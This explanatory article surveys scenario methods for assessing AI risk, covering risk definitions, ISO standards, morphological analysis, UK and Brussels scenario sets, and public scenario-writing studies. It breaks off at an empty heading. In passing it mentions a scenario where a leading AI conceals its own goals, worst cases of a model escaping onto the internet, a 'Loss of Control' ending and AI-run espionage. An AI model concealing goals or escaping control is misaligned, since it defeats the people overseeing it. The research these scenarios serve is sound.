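# Scenario methods for imagining how AI risks could cause harm

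## What a risk scenario is and where it fits in risk assessment

Scenario methods are techniques for describing possible futures in enough detail that people can examine and argue about them. Researchers, companies and public bodies use them to work out in advance how an AI system could hurt someone. The result is often a risk scenario, such as the short invented one that follows.

A welfare office puts a chatbot on its website to answer claimants' questions. The legislature then cuts the time for renewing a housing benefit from sixty days to thirty. The chatbot's underlying model was trained on the old rule, so the chatbot keeps telling people they have sixty days. A claimant asks in her second week, gets a confident answer, and files on day forty-five. The office rejects her claim as late, and she cannot pay the next month's rent.

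The chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. Large language models, which produce text, are the most familiar example. (Much of the risk literature uses "general-purpose AI" or "frontier AI" for roughly the same systems.) A scenario describes a possible future situation and how it comes about, which its author offers as plausible and not as a prediction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario more narrowly, as a logically ordered chain of events that leads from a single hazard to a concrete harm.

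A hazard is a source of potential harm, here the outdated rule in the model. Harm is the damage that results for people, society or the environment, here the unpaid rent. Events come between the two. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, counts any occurrence or change of circumstances as an event, including an expected thing that fails to happen. The chatbot's wrong answer is an event, and so is the form's failure to arrive by day thirty. The risk pathway is the whole causal chain from hazard to harm, including the safeguards that could break it, such as a weekly check of the chatbot's answers against current law.

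Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario should name the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. The welfare story does not meet this standard. Nobody in it checks the chatbot, but a reader cannot tell whether the office had planned a check that failed or had never thought of one, and these problems need different remedies.

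### Three questions about risk

Most of this work relies on the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They distinguish risk from uncertainty because risk also involves possible loss or damage. An heir who does not yet know whether she will receive one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk. They also distinguish risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner because of the difference in safeguards. Simple awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who does not.

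To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? A scenario is the answer to "what can happen?", and the other two questions make no sense until someone has supplied one. Kaplan and Garrick wrote each answer as a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. The risk R is then the complete set of triplets:

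R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) gives this as its working definition and notes that the nuclear power industry and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in particular have used it.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". Suppose one fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a thousand claimants lose their benefit, and another is certain to make one claimant lose hers. The products are equal, yet an office might reasonably treat the two faults very differently. Keeping the set of triplets preserves this distinction, which is lost in a single number. They also pointed out that each line of the list is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, just as "wrong deadline" covers an error of one day and an error of thirty. The analyst should draw the categories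 so that no event falls into more than one.

The hardest objection to this approach, already made by 1981, is that a finite analysis cannot list an infinite number of possible scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known American analysis of nuclear accidents, had raised it because they worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete, but rejected the conclusion that society should build no reactors, because the list for every alternative is incomplete too. They proposed adding an "other" category for all the scenarios nobody has described, and wanted analysts to assign it a probability based on the evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list.

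The strength of that evidence surely depends on how long people have been watching. Decades of reactor operation without a surprise are much better evidence about the surprises that remain than a few months of a new AI model in public use. People also can't design safeguards against possibilities they have grouped only as "other". Much of the purpose of scenario methods is to identify those possibilities and list them separately so that people can examine them.

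For AI, Touzet and colleagues say the three answers must be kept together, because a comprehensive picture of the risk requires scenarios, and a decision that trades one risk against another also requires estimates. They criticize public attempts to estimate AI risk for largely measuring only what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill describes a hazard, but estimating the risk also requires an account of who would use the skill, against whom, and past which defences.

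### The stages of risk assessment

ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a risk management process for organisations of any type. The organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks. It then assesses the risks in three stages. In risk identification, it finds, recognises and describes them. In risk analysis, it tries to understand them, including their causes, likelihood and consequences and the effectiveness of existing controls (ISO's word for safeguards). In risk evaluation, it compares the results with the criteria and makes a decision, which may be to change something, study the matter further or do nothing. In the treatment step that follows, the organisation chooses and carries out remedies. ISO presents the process as a sequence but warns that in practice it is iterative.

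In the identification step, the welfare office might record the risk that "the chatbot may give out an outdated deadline". In analysis, it considers how often the rules change, how many claimants rely on the chatbot for dates, and whether anyone would notice the error. In evaluation, it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Sources place scenarios at different steps in this sequence. ISO mentions them under analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses them under identification, as a way of finding consequences, and adds that the results feed into later modelling. The choice of step matters little, because assessors have to describe a scenario before they can estimate anything about it, and trying to estimate often exposes a gap in the description.

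The definition of risk matters more. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Both Touzet and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for advanced AI, and the welfare office example illustrates a possible reason. If the office's objective is shorter telephone queues, the chatbot may serve that objective very well while claimants lose their homes. ISO does tell organisations to consider stakeholders' views when they set their criteria, but the objectives are still the organisation's own. ISO is now revising ISO 31000 and closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third edition in March 2026.

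The techniques themselves are in a companion standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Risk management* (2019), which practitioners call IEC 31010. It gives guidance on choosing techniques and summarises a wide range of them, including scenario analysis, fault trees and event trees (diagrams of causes and outcomes), computer simulation and the risk register, in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified. Ziosi and colleagues describe scenario analysis as forward-chaining, which means the analyst starts from a condition and works towards its consequences. For the near future this can mean extending past trends, and for the more distant future it means constructing imaginary but credible situations.

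### Kinds of scenario and where they came from

In 2006, Börjeson and colleagues sorted scenarios by the question each is meant to answer. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a 2025 review by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, describes the three types. Predictive scenarios address "What will happen?", explorative scenarios address "What can happen?", and normative scenarios address "How can a specific target be reached?" The welfare office could use all three. It might forecast how many claimants will consult the chatbot next year, imagine what follows if the law changes but the model does not, or start from a future in which no claimant loses money through bad advice and work out what reaching it would require.

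Risk scenarios are explorative, as the wording of Kaplan and Garrick's opening question implies. A scenario is better judged by whether it was plausible and coherent and drew attention to something people could act on. Whether it came true, as one would ask of a forecast, is a poor test because an office may read the scenario, add a weekly check, and so prevent what it described.

The study of AI now draws on two traditions of explorative work, which use stories for rather different purposes. Barnett and colleagues date the use of narrative scenarios in research to the 1950s, when early work covered military planning, public policy and business strategy. Most people associate the method's beginnings with Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, and the oil company Shell later made it famous in business. Planners in this tradition write several futures side by side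 so that a decision-maker can see how a strategy would fare in each. They value consistency and expect the exercise to end in a decision.

The other tradition is speculative or critical design, in which designers make things for imagined futures to provoke discussion, not to sell. Design fiction is the branch that shows an invented technology in use, through a story, a film or an everyday object. *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) collects 40 methods for foreseeing the harmful side effects of new technology. It classes 19 as speculative and critical design and only 7 as scenario planning; most of the rest belong to technology assessment, a more formal study of social effects. Four of the 40 deliberately push their users towards dystopia. That is a legitimate way to unsettle a design team, but a story written for that purpose gives no basis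 for judging how likely it is, so an assessor who uses it has to estimate its probability separately.

### Why foundation models call for imagination

An engineer assessing a pump knows what it is for and can look up how similar pumps have failed. The developer of a foundation model does not know all the ways others will use it and has little information about how such models have failed. Ziosi and colleagues argue that an assessment must therefore cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

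Ziosi and colleagues note that assessors often examine a model early in its life, while much of the serious harm emerges later, once the model is part of a widely used application. In the welfare example, a test before release would have found nothing wrong, because sixty days was the correct answer at the time. The answer became harmful only because the law changed, the office did not update its chatbot and a claimant trusted it. Nobody could have foreseen that combination by examining the model alone, but someone who had worked at the office's front desk might have thought of it quickly.

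Records of past incidents are of limited help. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But many such databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may capture the incidents that drew the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. A housing claim that arrives fifteen days late, for example, is unlikely to make the news. Touzet and colleagues add a difficulty specific to AI. Developers train models on data instead of assembling them from parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint for working out how a model might fail. The record will improve as incidents accumulate, but the models and their uses are changing at the same time.

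These difficulties reflect a more general one, the Collingridge dilemma, named after a writer on the control of technology in the early 1980s. Diefenbach and colleagues explain that intervening is easy while a technology is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify intervening. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built their lives and institutions around the technology, and it is much harder to control.

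Scenarios are an attempt to get some of the knowledge early. They cannot remove the dilemma, because an imagined harm is a weaker reason to delay a product than an observed one, and a company that wants to release the product will point this out. Diefenbach and colleagues concede that companies may also ignore side effects for commercial reasons, and foresight cannot prevent that. Still, some precautions, such as the weekly check of the chatbot, take so little effort that a plausible scenario is enough to justify them.

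### Scenario research in computing

Barnett and colleagues studied how computing researchers use scenarios to explore emerging technologies. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 and added four by hand from a conference on AI ethics, for a total of 555 records. They excluded 436 after reading the abstracts, many because the papers used "scenario" in another sense, such as a set of road conditions for testing a self-driving car. They read the other 119 in full and kept 59.

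The practice has grown quickly. An average of two papers a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, compared with 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, and all but one of those 21 appeared in 2022 or later.

The reviewers assigned each paper one main purpose, and for only ten papers it was to anticipate threats and risks. Another 22 aimed to learn what stakeholders need and value, 12 to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures of their own, ten to provoke ethical reflection, and five to explore how people perceive novel technologies. The categories surely overlap in practice, since social housing tenants who are asked what they need from a smart lock will soon describe what could go wrong with it. Still, this literature on risk is small, and four of its ten papers are studies of AI from 2024. The planners' and designers' traditions visibly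 mix in these ten papers, of which five call their method "scenario-based", four call it "speculative design" and one calls it "speculative fiction".

It also matters who imagines the scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They concluded that risk is relative to the observer. If so, a claimant and a software developer will see different risks in the same chatbot. Barnett and colleagues found that 56 of the 59 papers involved participants in some way. The most common way, used in 21 papers, was consultation, where participants rank or comment on material the researchers give them. In 19 of those 21 papers, only experts had written the scenarios.

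The search behind this count covered only one library and may have missed relevant papers, because it looked in titles and abstracts for a list of phrases that includes "speculative design" and "scenario building" but not "design fiction". Scenarios that companies and governments write for their own use rarely become research papers, so the 59 are a sample of the academic side of a larger practice.

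## Choosing the system, the time horizon and the uncertainties

Someone has to set the scope of the exercise before anyone writes a scenario. This mainly means deciding which model or use to cover, which people's harm to count, how many years to look ahead, and which facts about the world may differ between versions of the scenario. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the scope determines which impacts an assessment emphasises and which stakeholders the assessors consult. A harm outside the scope will probably not turn up later, because nobody is looking for it.

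The system can be a model, one product built on it, or AI in general. Studying the model alone is quickest but misses harms that arise in use, as with the welfare chatbot. A study of AI in general can cover unemployment and war, but is little help to a company preparing next month's release.

Scenario writers can easily choose whose harm counts without noticing. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that discovers racial bias in its software for screening job applicants. Policymakers and campaigners may see a threat to rights and equality, while the company may worry more about its reputation and lost sales. If each side wrote a scenario about this bias, the two scenarios would end in different harms.

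A longer time horizon requires the writer to invent more. In a scenario that covers a few months, the writer can assume that most of the world stays the same, including the law and the state of the technology. Over several years these things change, and the writer has to describe how.

### Scenario analysis for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, adapted scenario analysis for firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or outperforms people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks). They reviewed risk assessment in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than 100 techniques, and selected ten that seemed useful for catastrophic risks from AI. Three of the ten are for identifying risks, including scenario analysis, in which analysts reason forwards,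 and the fishbone method, in which they reason backwards from an unwanted event to its causes.

Participants start with an issue, such as how competitive the market for AI will be in two years. They identify the few events or trends most likely to shape the outcome, called driving forces. For the market, these might include the release of models that anyone can download and the approach regulators take. For technical progress, one might be a breakthrough that stops models from producing made-up facts. The participants then combine the forces in every consistent way and write a story about how each combination could unfold.

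The participants look for risks only after they have the stories. In the same workshop or a later one, they take each story in turn and discuss which risks it would create or make worse. Each story describes a state of the world, so they have to use this discussion to find risk scenarios in the narrow sense, which are chains from one hazard to one harm. They finish with strategies and emergency plans, which are part of treating risks rather than assessing them.

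The simplest way to combine driving forces is a two-by-two grid, or scenario matrix. Participants choose the two most important forces, give each two states, and get four scenarios. Koessler and Schuett illustrate it with the energy industry, crossing the government's approach (interventionist or laissez-faire) with the development of natural gas (favourable or unfavourable). An AI company planning a release two years from now might draw this grid:

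| | Governments require safety tests before release | Governments require no tests |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable models lag far behind | A few companies control the strongest models and show regulators their test results | A few companies control the strongest models, and each decides alone what is safe |
| Downloadable models nearly match the best | Companies pass the tests, but users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy | Anyone can run a strong model that nobody has tested |

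The company's safeguards protect the public less in the bottom row than in the top row, because a criminal can use a downloaded model if the company's chatbot refuses to help. The company might have missed this if it had tested only its own product.

The grid is easy to explain, but it holds everything else constant. This one leaves out jobs, war and whether the model works. The two forces should also be independent of each other, since otherwise one of the four boxes may describe an impossible world. Koessler and Schuett concede that scenario analysis offers no guidance on choosing the forces and depends heavily on participants' knowledge. They mention an alternative, the event tree, in which participants lay out yes-or-no events in chronological order, so that three events give up to eight endings.

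Koessler and Schuett also describe a version for emergencies, in which participants list worst cases, such as a leaked model or one that escapes onto the internet, and work out what would follow from each. They recommend that companies do this alongside scenarios for several horizons, from the next few months to several years. Companies can then treat a series of events that matches a dangerous scenario as a warning sign and a reason to act. They add that there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way come about.

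### Morphological analysis

Most questions about AI involve more than two important uncertainties. Analysts can handle several at once with morphological analysis. They list the uncertainties, give each a small number of possible states, form every combination, and strike out the inconsistent ones.

Suppose a team picks five uncertainties: how capable AI is, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how much countries cooperate. If each can be low, medium or high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, far too many to write up or even read carefully.

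The team can avoid judging all 243 combinations by looking at two uncertainties at a time. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so the team has 90 short questions to answer. One is whether AI could be weak yet in use almost everywhere. If the team decides that it could not, it drops every scenario that combines those two states. The other three uncertainties can take any of their states, so the first rejection removes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 scenarios. Later rejections may remove fewer, because earlier ones may have already removed some of the same scenarios.

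| Pair the team rejects | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability with high use | 27 | 216 |
| High capability with low use | 27 | 189 |
| High safety with open access | 21 | 168 |
| High safety with low cooperation | 14 | 154 |

Four of the 90 answers have removed more than a third of the combinations. A real team would answer the rest too, but even a strict check usually leaves more scenarios than anyone can use. The team then needs to choose a few that differ sharply. A simple rule is to accept a new scenario only if it differs from every one already chosen on at least three of the five uncertainties. Many sets of scenarios will satisfy this rule, so the team still has to use judgement to choose one.

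In general, n uncertainties with k states each give kⁿ combinations but only k² × n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states to check, and the difference grows quickly with n. However, checking only pairs misses any three states that are compatible two at a time but impossible together.

### The UK government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science used this method for *AI 2030 Scenarios*. Officials developed the scenarios in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and the government published them in April 2025. They drew up 27 uncertainties from desk research and workshops, then grouped them into the five in the example above. They gave each of the five only two states, a plausible extreme in either direction for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They acknowledged that this was unrealistically binary. The team tested each state against every other, rejected the implausible combinations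 and kept 13. Experts then voted to help select five that were diverse and interesting. Over 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and rounds of review.

The team then restored some of the detail it had removed and scored each future from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
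|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Openness of access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Extent of use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation between countries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The four rejections in the worked example would have eliminated three of these futures, if scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high. Unpredictable Advanced AI combines high capability with low use, while AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combine high safety with low cooperation. These futures look reasonable, even though the rejections did too. A consistency check therefore reflects what the people doing it believe about the world, and readers need to see the rejected pairs to disagree with them.

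The team also left out any new action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against each future. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require such action, so the team deliberately included no largely benign scenario. As a result, no future scores above 3 for cooperation in the last row. A reader who took the five futures as a survey of what is likely would be too pessimistic.

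The Government Office for Science published a new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026. It broadly keeps the earlier uncertainties but separates job losses from AI use, because wide use can either replace workers or help them. There are now six uncertainties, each scored on a five-point scale, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. The ends of the scales have also moved. In 2023, low capability meant a system that answers when called upon, under human oversight. In the new edition, even the lowest score describes AI substantially more capable than the AI of 2026.

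The five new futures follow three paths of technical progress. Progress slows in Slow Burn, where AI causes less disruption than expected, and in Open Frontier, where freely available models spread both opportunity and misuse. It continues in Augmented Growth, where people stay involved in most tasks, and in Transformation Economy, where AI displaces much of the office workforce. It accelerates in Take-Off, where the leading system conceals goals of its own. The team added Augmented Growth partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Its outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle. The narratives run to 2030, with a few points about 2040, for which the Government Office for Science considers outcomes much more uncertain.

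### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used the same method for a different purpose and got rather different futures. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, and developed their scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. They started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible.

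Two of the nine concern what AI can do: whether AI agents can reliably carry out routine office tasks, and whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Two concern safety: whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers know how to keep very capable systems pursuing their intended goals. One is whether the public can download a very powerful model. The remaining four concern competition and cooperation: whether the American lead over China is narrow, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, whether the two governments are racing, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement.

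Each parameter is either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers ruled out pairs of values and some triplets. For example, they judged that the US and China would not race at full speed unless AI was already accelerating AI research, which alone eliminates 128 combinations. They also ruled out a world with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. This is contradictory only if the front-runner is American, because it would then have to be both a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. The rejection therefore rests on an unstated assumption about who is winning.

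The Centre for Future Generations also left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these worlds plausible but less relevant to policymakers. This is a defensible way to limit the number of scenarios, but a minister deciding whether to restrict downloadable models would surely want to consider a future in which they did no great harm.

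The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types by similarity and drafted them year by year. It then consulted 20 experts from universities, government and civil society, including members of the project behind AI 2027, another AI scenario. It excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep commercial interests out. The UK team, by contrast, accepted advice from Google DeepMind and IBM. Excluding those with industry ties protects independence but also shuts out people who know what unreleased models can do.

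The review changed the content. The first draft of the arms-race scenario ended in acute conflict. Reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, and the team wrote both endings. It finished with five scenarios, each with two endings:

- The Plateau: A Bright Winter, or Decentralised Mayhem
- Big AI: The Agent Economy, or Silicon Blackmail
- Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia, or Unstable Pause
- Arms Race: Hot War, or Multipolar World
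- Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution, or Loss of Control

The British and Brussels sets differ most clearly in how they treat work. The Centre regarded job losses and the speed of uptake as consequences of other parameters and dropped both from its core list. The UK team treated AI use as an uncertainty from the beginning and later gave job losses their own scale. An employment ministry would therefore get more from the British scenarios, while a foreign ministry might prefer the Centre's. Neither team estimated how likely its futures were, so the sets cannot show which future deserves the most preparation.

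### The dispute over present and speculative harms

Both teams focused on the most capable AI, and some researchers object to this focus. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues name the UK's AI Safety Summit among the initiatives that gave too much weight to global catastrophe. They argue that speculation about extreme events distracts from harms AI already causes. These harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, which also have little say in decisions about AI.

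A review intended to make existing harms visible examined 167 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the biosphere. The papers cover discrimination, misinformation, breaches of privacy, exploitation of workers and the use of natural resources. Many had not been peer reviewed, and the review treated them only as an indication of the range of concerns. The papers show that this range is broad, but they cannot show that talk of catastrophe caused anyone to neglect these concerns, which would take evidence about budgets or official agendas.

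Koessler and Schuett agree that present harms are serious and warrant significant attention. They argue for looking further ahead because a catastrophe from AI has never happened and most likely would not happen twice. A record of such events would come too late to use, so companies should plan for a variety of possibilities in advance. But the same argument would justify preparing for any disaster someone can imagine. It works only if the event is likely enough to be worth the effort, and experts disagree about that. In 2023 the Government Office for Science reported that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely, with few plausible routes to them, and wanted more attention to current risks.

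So the two sides disagree partly about probability and partly about whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. The second disagreement is practical. A company can use much the same methods to write a three-month scenario about discrimination in hiring and a five-year scenario about losing control of a model, but the same few people may have to write both.

Each frame also has its own gaps. Both sets of scenarios treat electricity mainly as a limit on how fast AI can grow, while the critics consider the use of natural resources a harm in itself. The Government Office for Science admits that its "techno-political framing" does not explicitly cover social effects, and suggests that users develop points such as loneliness and job quality further. The Centre for Future Generations chose not to explore day-to-day disruption or particular sectors in depth. A frame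 based on documented harms leaves out those nobody has documented yet, and what has been documented can change quickly. In 2025, after the critics' review, Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Users can fill some of these gaps by narrowing broad scenarios to their own field. The UK's health department examined how three of the 2026 scenarios would affect patients, staff and equity, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible. But it chose only scenarios with advanced AI and left out the two in which progress slows, so it did not consider a future in which hospitals come to depend on AI that never becomes fully reliable.

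## Scenario writing by experts and the public

In scenario writing, researchers ask experts, members of the public or both to write short stories about a technology's effects, and then analyse the stories. The British and Brussels teams, by contrast, took advice from outsiders but wrote their scenarios themselves. In computing, it is still uncommon for members of the public to write scenarios. Experts alone wrote them in most of the consultation studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed.

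### Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning

A version designed for generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) is called scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) proposed it in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* to fill gaps in impact assessment, in which companies and regulators work out a system's likely effects.

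They have four complaints about current practice. Whoever runs an assessment chooses which impacts to examine, and European law leaves much of this to the companies that provide the technology. Most assessments draw on academic literature, corporate reports and expert judgement, although the people a system affects often know its harms best. Assessors also favour impacts they can count, so they give less weight to damage to human rights, which is harder to count. Finally, because the law requires them to consider only known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks, assessors use established measures that cannot detect an impact nobody has thought of.

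The name "scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning" describes the method. It is scenario-based because it mainly produces written stories. It is sociotechnical because the stories are about people using the technology, and the effects of a general chatbot depend heavily on what its users ask it to do. Envisioning means looking ahead to impacts that are not yet known. Participants can join through a survey or a workshop. After a briefing on what the technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing, each writes a story alone and then reflects on it. Researchers might ask which values lay behind the story, how someone could prevent the harm, or whether a proposed law would help.

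Policymakers and auditors can read the stories directly. Researchers can also sort the impacts into types, count how often each occurs and compare groups of writers, while keeping quotations to preserve context. With a large enough sample, they can test whether a writer's age or attitudes predict the risks in the story. Kieslich and colleagues intend the approach to supplement existing assessments, not replace them. They developed it in three peer-reviewed studies from 2024: a large-scale one on generative AI in the news, one on people's future with chatbots, and one in which language models rewrote scenarios to test policies.

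### A scenario-writing study of legal disputes

The same three researchers later applied the method to the law and published their instructions, so readers can follow the whole procedure. In *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) collected 100 stories about how generative AI might affect legal disputes. They recruited the writers in March and April 2025 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research. The sample had 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in the EU, and the same numbers in the US. A legal professional was anyone who had told Prolific that they worked in the legal sector or in a legal role.

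The briefing listed capabilities of generative AI, such as summarising, translating, drafting official documents and giving legal advice. It named four weaknesses: the technology makes mistakes, handles sensitive personal data, can be biased and may not understand the context of a question. It also described current uses in law, including research and predicting case outcomes.

The researchers asked writers to draw on their own experience and knowledge to write a fictional story of at least 300 words, set five years ahead in the society where they lived. The story needed a time and place, characters with motives and goals, and a plot in which actions and events led to some impact. The date limits how much the writer can invent, and a character with a goal has a reason to use the tool. To complete the plot, the writer also has to say what happened and to whom, rather than just answering "bias"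 as they could on a questionnaire.

Writers had to spend at least 25 minutes on the story, took 43 to 50 minutes on average to complete the survey, and were paid ten euros. They promised not to use a language model, but the researchers also ran every story through a detection program. If the program put the probability that a language model had been used above 80 per cent, they asked the writer to withdraw if it was right. This removed 19 stories, 15 of them American, and the researchers kept recruiting until each group had 25.

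In one story by an American citizen, a man named Mark drives into a pile-up caused by debris from a truck. He asks a chatbot who was at fault, and it tells him that he was not. He does not mention that he was between insurers and uninsured. Months later, a debt collector demands $20,000, and he settles for monthly payments he can barely afford. The story is a fairly complete risk scenario, and it points to a possible safeguard, since the chatbot could have asked whether he was insured.

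To compare such stories, a researcher labels the passages that describe a use, a risk or a benefit. In Mark's case, the use is consultation, and the risks might be dependence on what the user types in and excessive trust. Kieslich and colleagues grouped their risk labels into five broad categories: failures and limitations of the AI (including dependence on user input), relational risks (including excessive trust), governance (such as nobody being accountable), bias and injustice, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. One of the narrower labels was outdated training data, the fault in the welfare office's chatbot.

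Each broad category counted only once per story, so a group of 25 could score at most 125 for risks, which had five categories, and 100 for benefits, which had four.

| Group | Risk count | Benefit count | What stood out, apart from AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legal professionals | 30 | 23 | Bias and injustice |
| US citizens | 27 | 27 | Bias and injustice |
| EU citizens | 23 | 14 | Loss of human contact and other relational risks |
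| US legal professionals | 21 | 25 | Few risks of any kind |

Failures of the AI itself were the most common risk in every group. Both groups of legal professionals wrote more than citizens about socioeconomic harm, such as lost jobs and damaged reputations, though no group wrote about it much. By these counts, EU citizens raised fewer risks than American citizens, although Kieslich and colleagues describe the EU citizens as more critical. The EU citizens' stories were gloomier mainly because they contained so few benefits.

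None of these differences is well established. The average story touched on only about one of the five risk categories, one researcher did the initial coding, and a change of a few stories would reorder the table. The groups' average ages also differed, from 30 among EU citizens to 40 among US legal professionals. Any contrast between the regions might therefore have little to do with their regulation, which was the reason for comparing them. The researchers treat the counts as exploratory and ran no statistical tests.

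The stories are more useful for their detail. A European legal professional imagined an AI that studies the evidence from a car accident and produces a witness statement, which raises the question of how a court should treat that statement. An American legal professional wrote about Doug, who has ChatGPT draft his divorce petition. The draft follows state law but not the local court's rules, and the judge dismisses it. Doug concludes that the court is prejudiced against men and keeps using ChatGPT. Because he blames the judge, a developer relying on user complaints would not learn about the problem from him.

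The researchers also matched risks and benefits to particular uses of AI. Writers expected large savings from using AI to decide cases, but feared it would make errors and be biased. They seldom mentioned risks in routine case management. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that regulators with limited resources could use these findings to decide which uses to examine first.

### Particip-AI

A story takes a long time to write and to analyse. Mun, Jiang and colleagues, in *Particip-AI*, divided the work into short questions and put them to 295 people in the US. They used Prolific too, but recruited equally from ten groups, formed from five ethnic categories and two age ranges. The survey has four steps:

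1. Participants brainstorm uses for two imaginary technologies. Tech-X resembles today's generative AI, and Tech-X 10 is a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge. They choose the use they think AI would change most drastically.
2. They describe the benefits of developing that use, the harm if someone misuses it and the harm if it works badly. For each, they name the people most affected and rate the size of the impact.
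3. They do the same for a world in which nobody develops it.
4. They decide whether anyone should develop it, and say how confident they are.

Three researchers developed the coding scheme using about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then applied most of the scheme to the rest. On a set that both GPT-4 and the human coders had coded, their agreement was moderate to substantial.

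When asked about misuse, 35 per cent of participants described social and psychological harm, such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, and 33 per cent described economic harm. About 6 per cent mentioned human extinction as a result of misuse. When asked about poor performance, 34 per cent described economic harm and 30 per cent described physical harm, such as injury from bad medical advice. Participants often described economic harm but rated it less severe than physical harm.

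The third step is unusual in risk assessment. About a third of participants thought that doing without their chosen use would limit human potential, for example by leaving people with tedious work, and 17 per cent saw no harm in doing without it. However, 43 per cent thought people would grow more without it, by learning skills and relying less on technology. Ratings of the world without the application predicted the final verdict better than ratings of the world with it. A welfare office could also ask what would happen without a faulty chatbot, since claimants may then have to wait an hour on the telephone.

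In the end, 83 per cent of participants said that someone should develop the use they had picked. This is to be expected, since they had invented it and 86 per cent had said at the start that a technology like Tech-X should exist. Among those who rejected their own idea, 55 per cent also wanted no Tech-X at all, compared with 14 per cent of the whole sample. Some participants may therefore have begun with a general opinion of AI and rated the harms to match it.

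### What people see and miss

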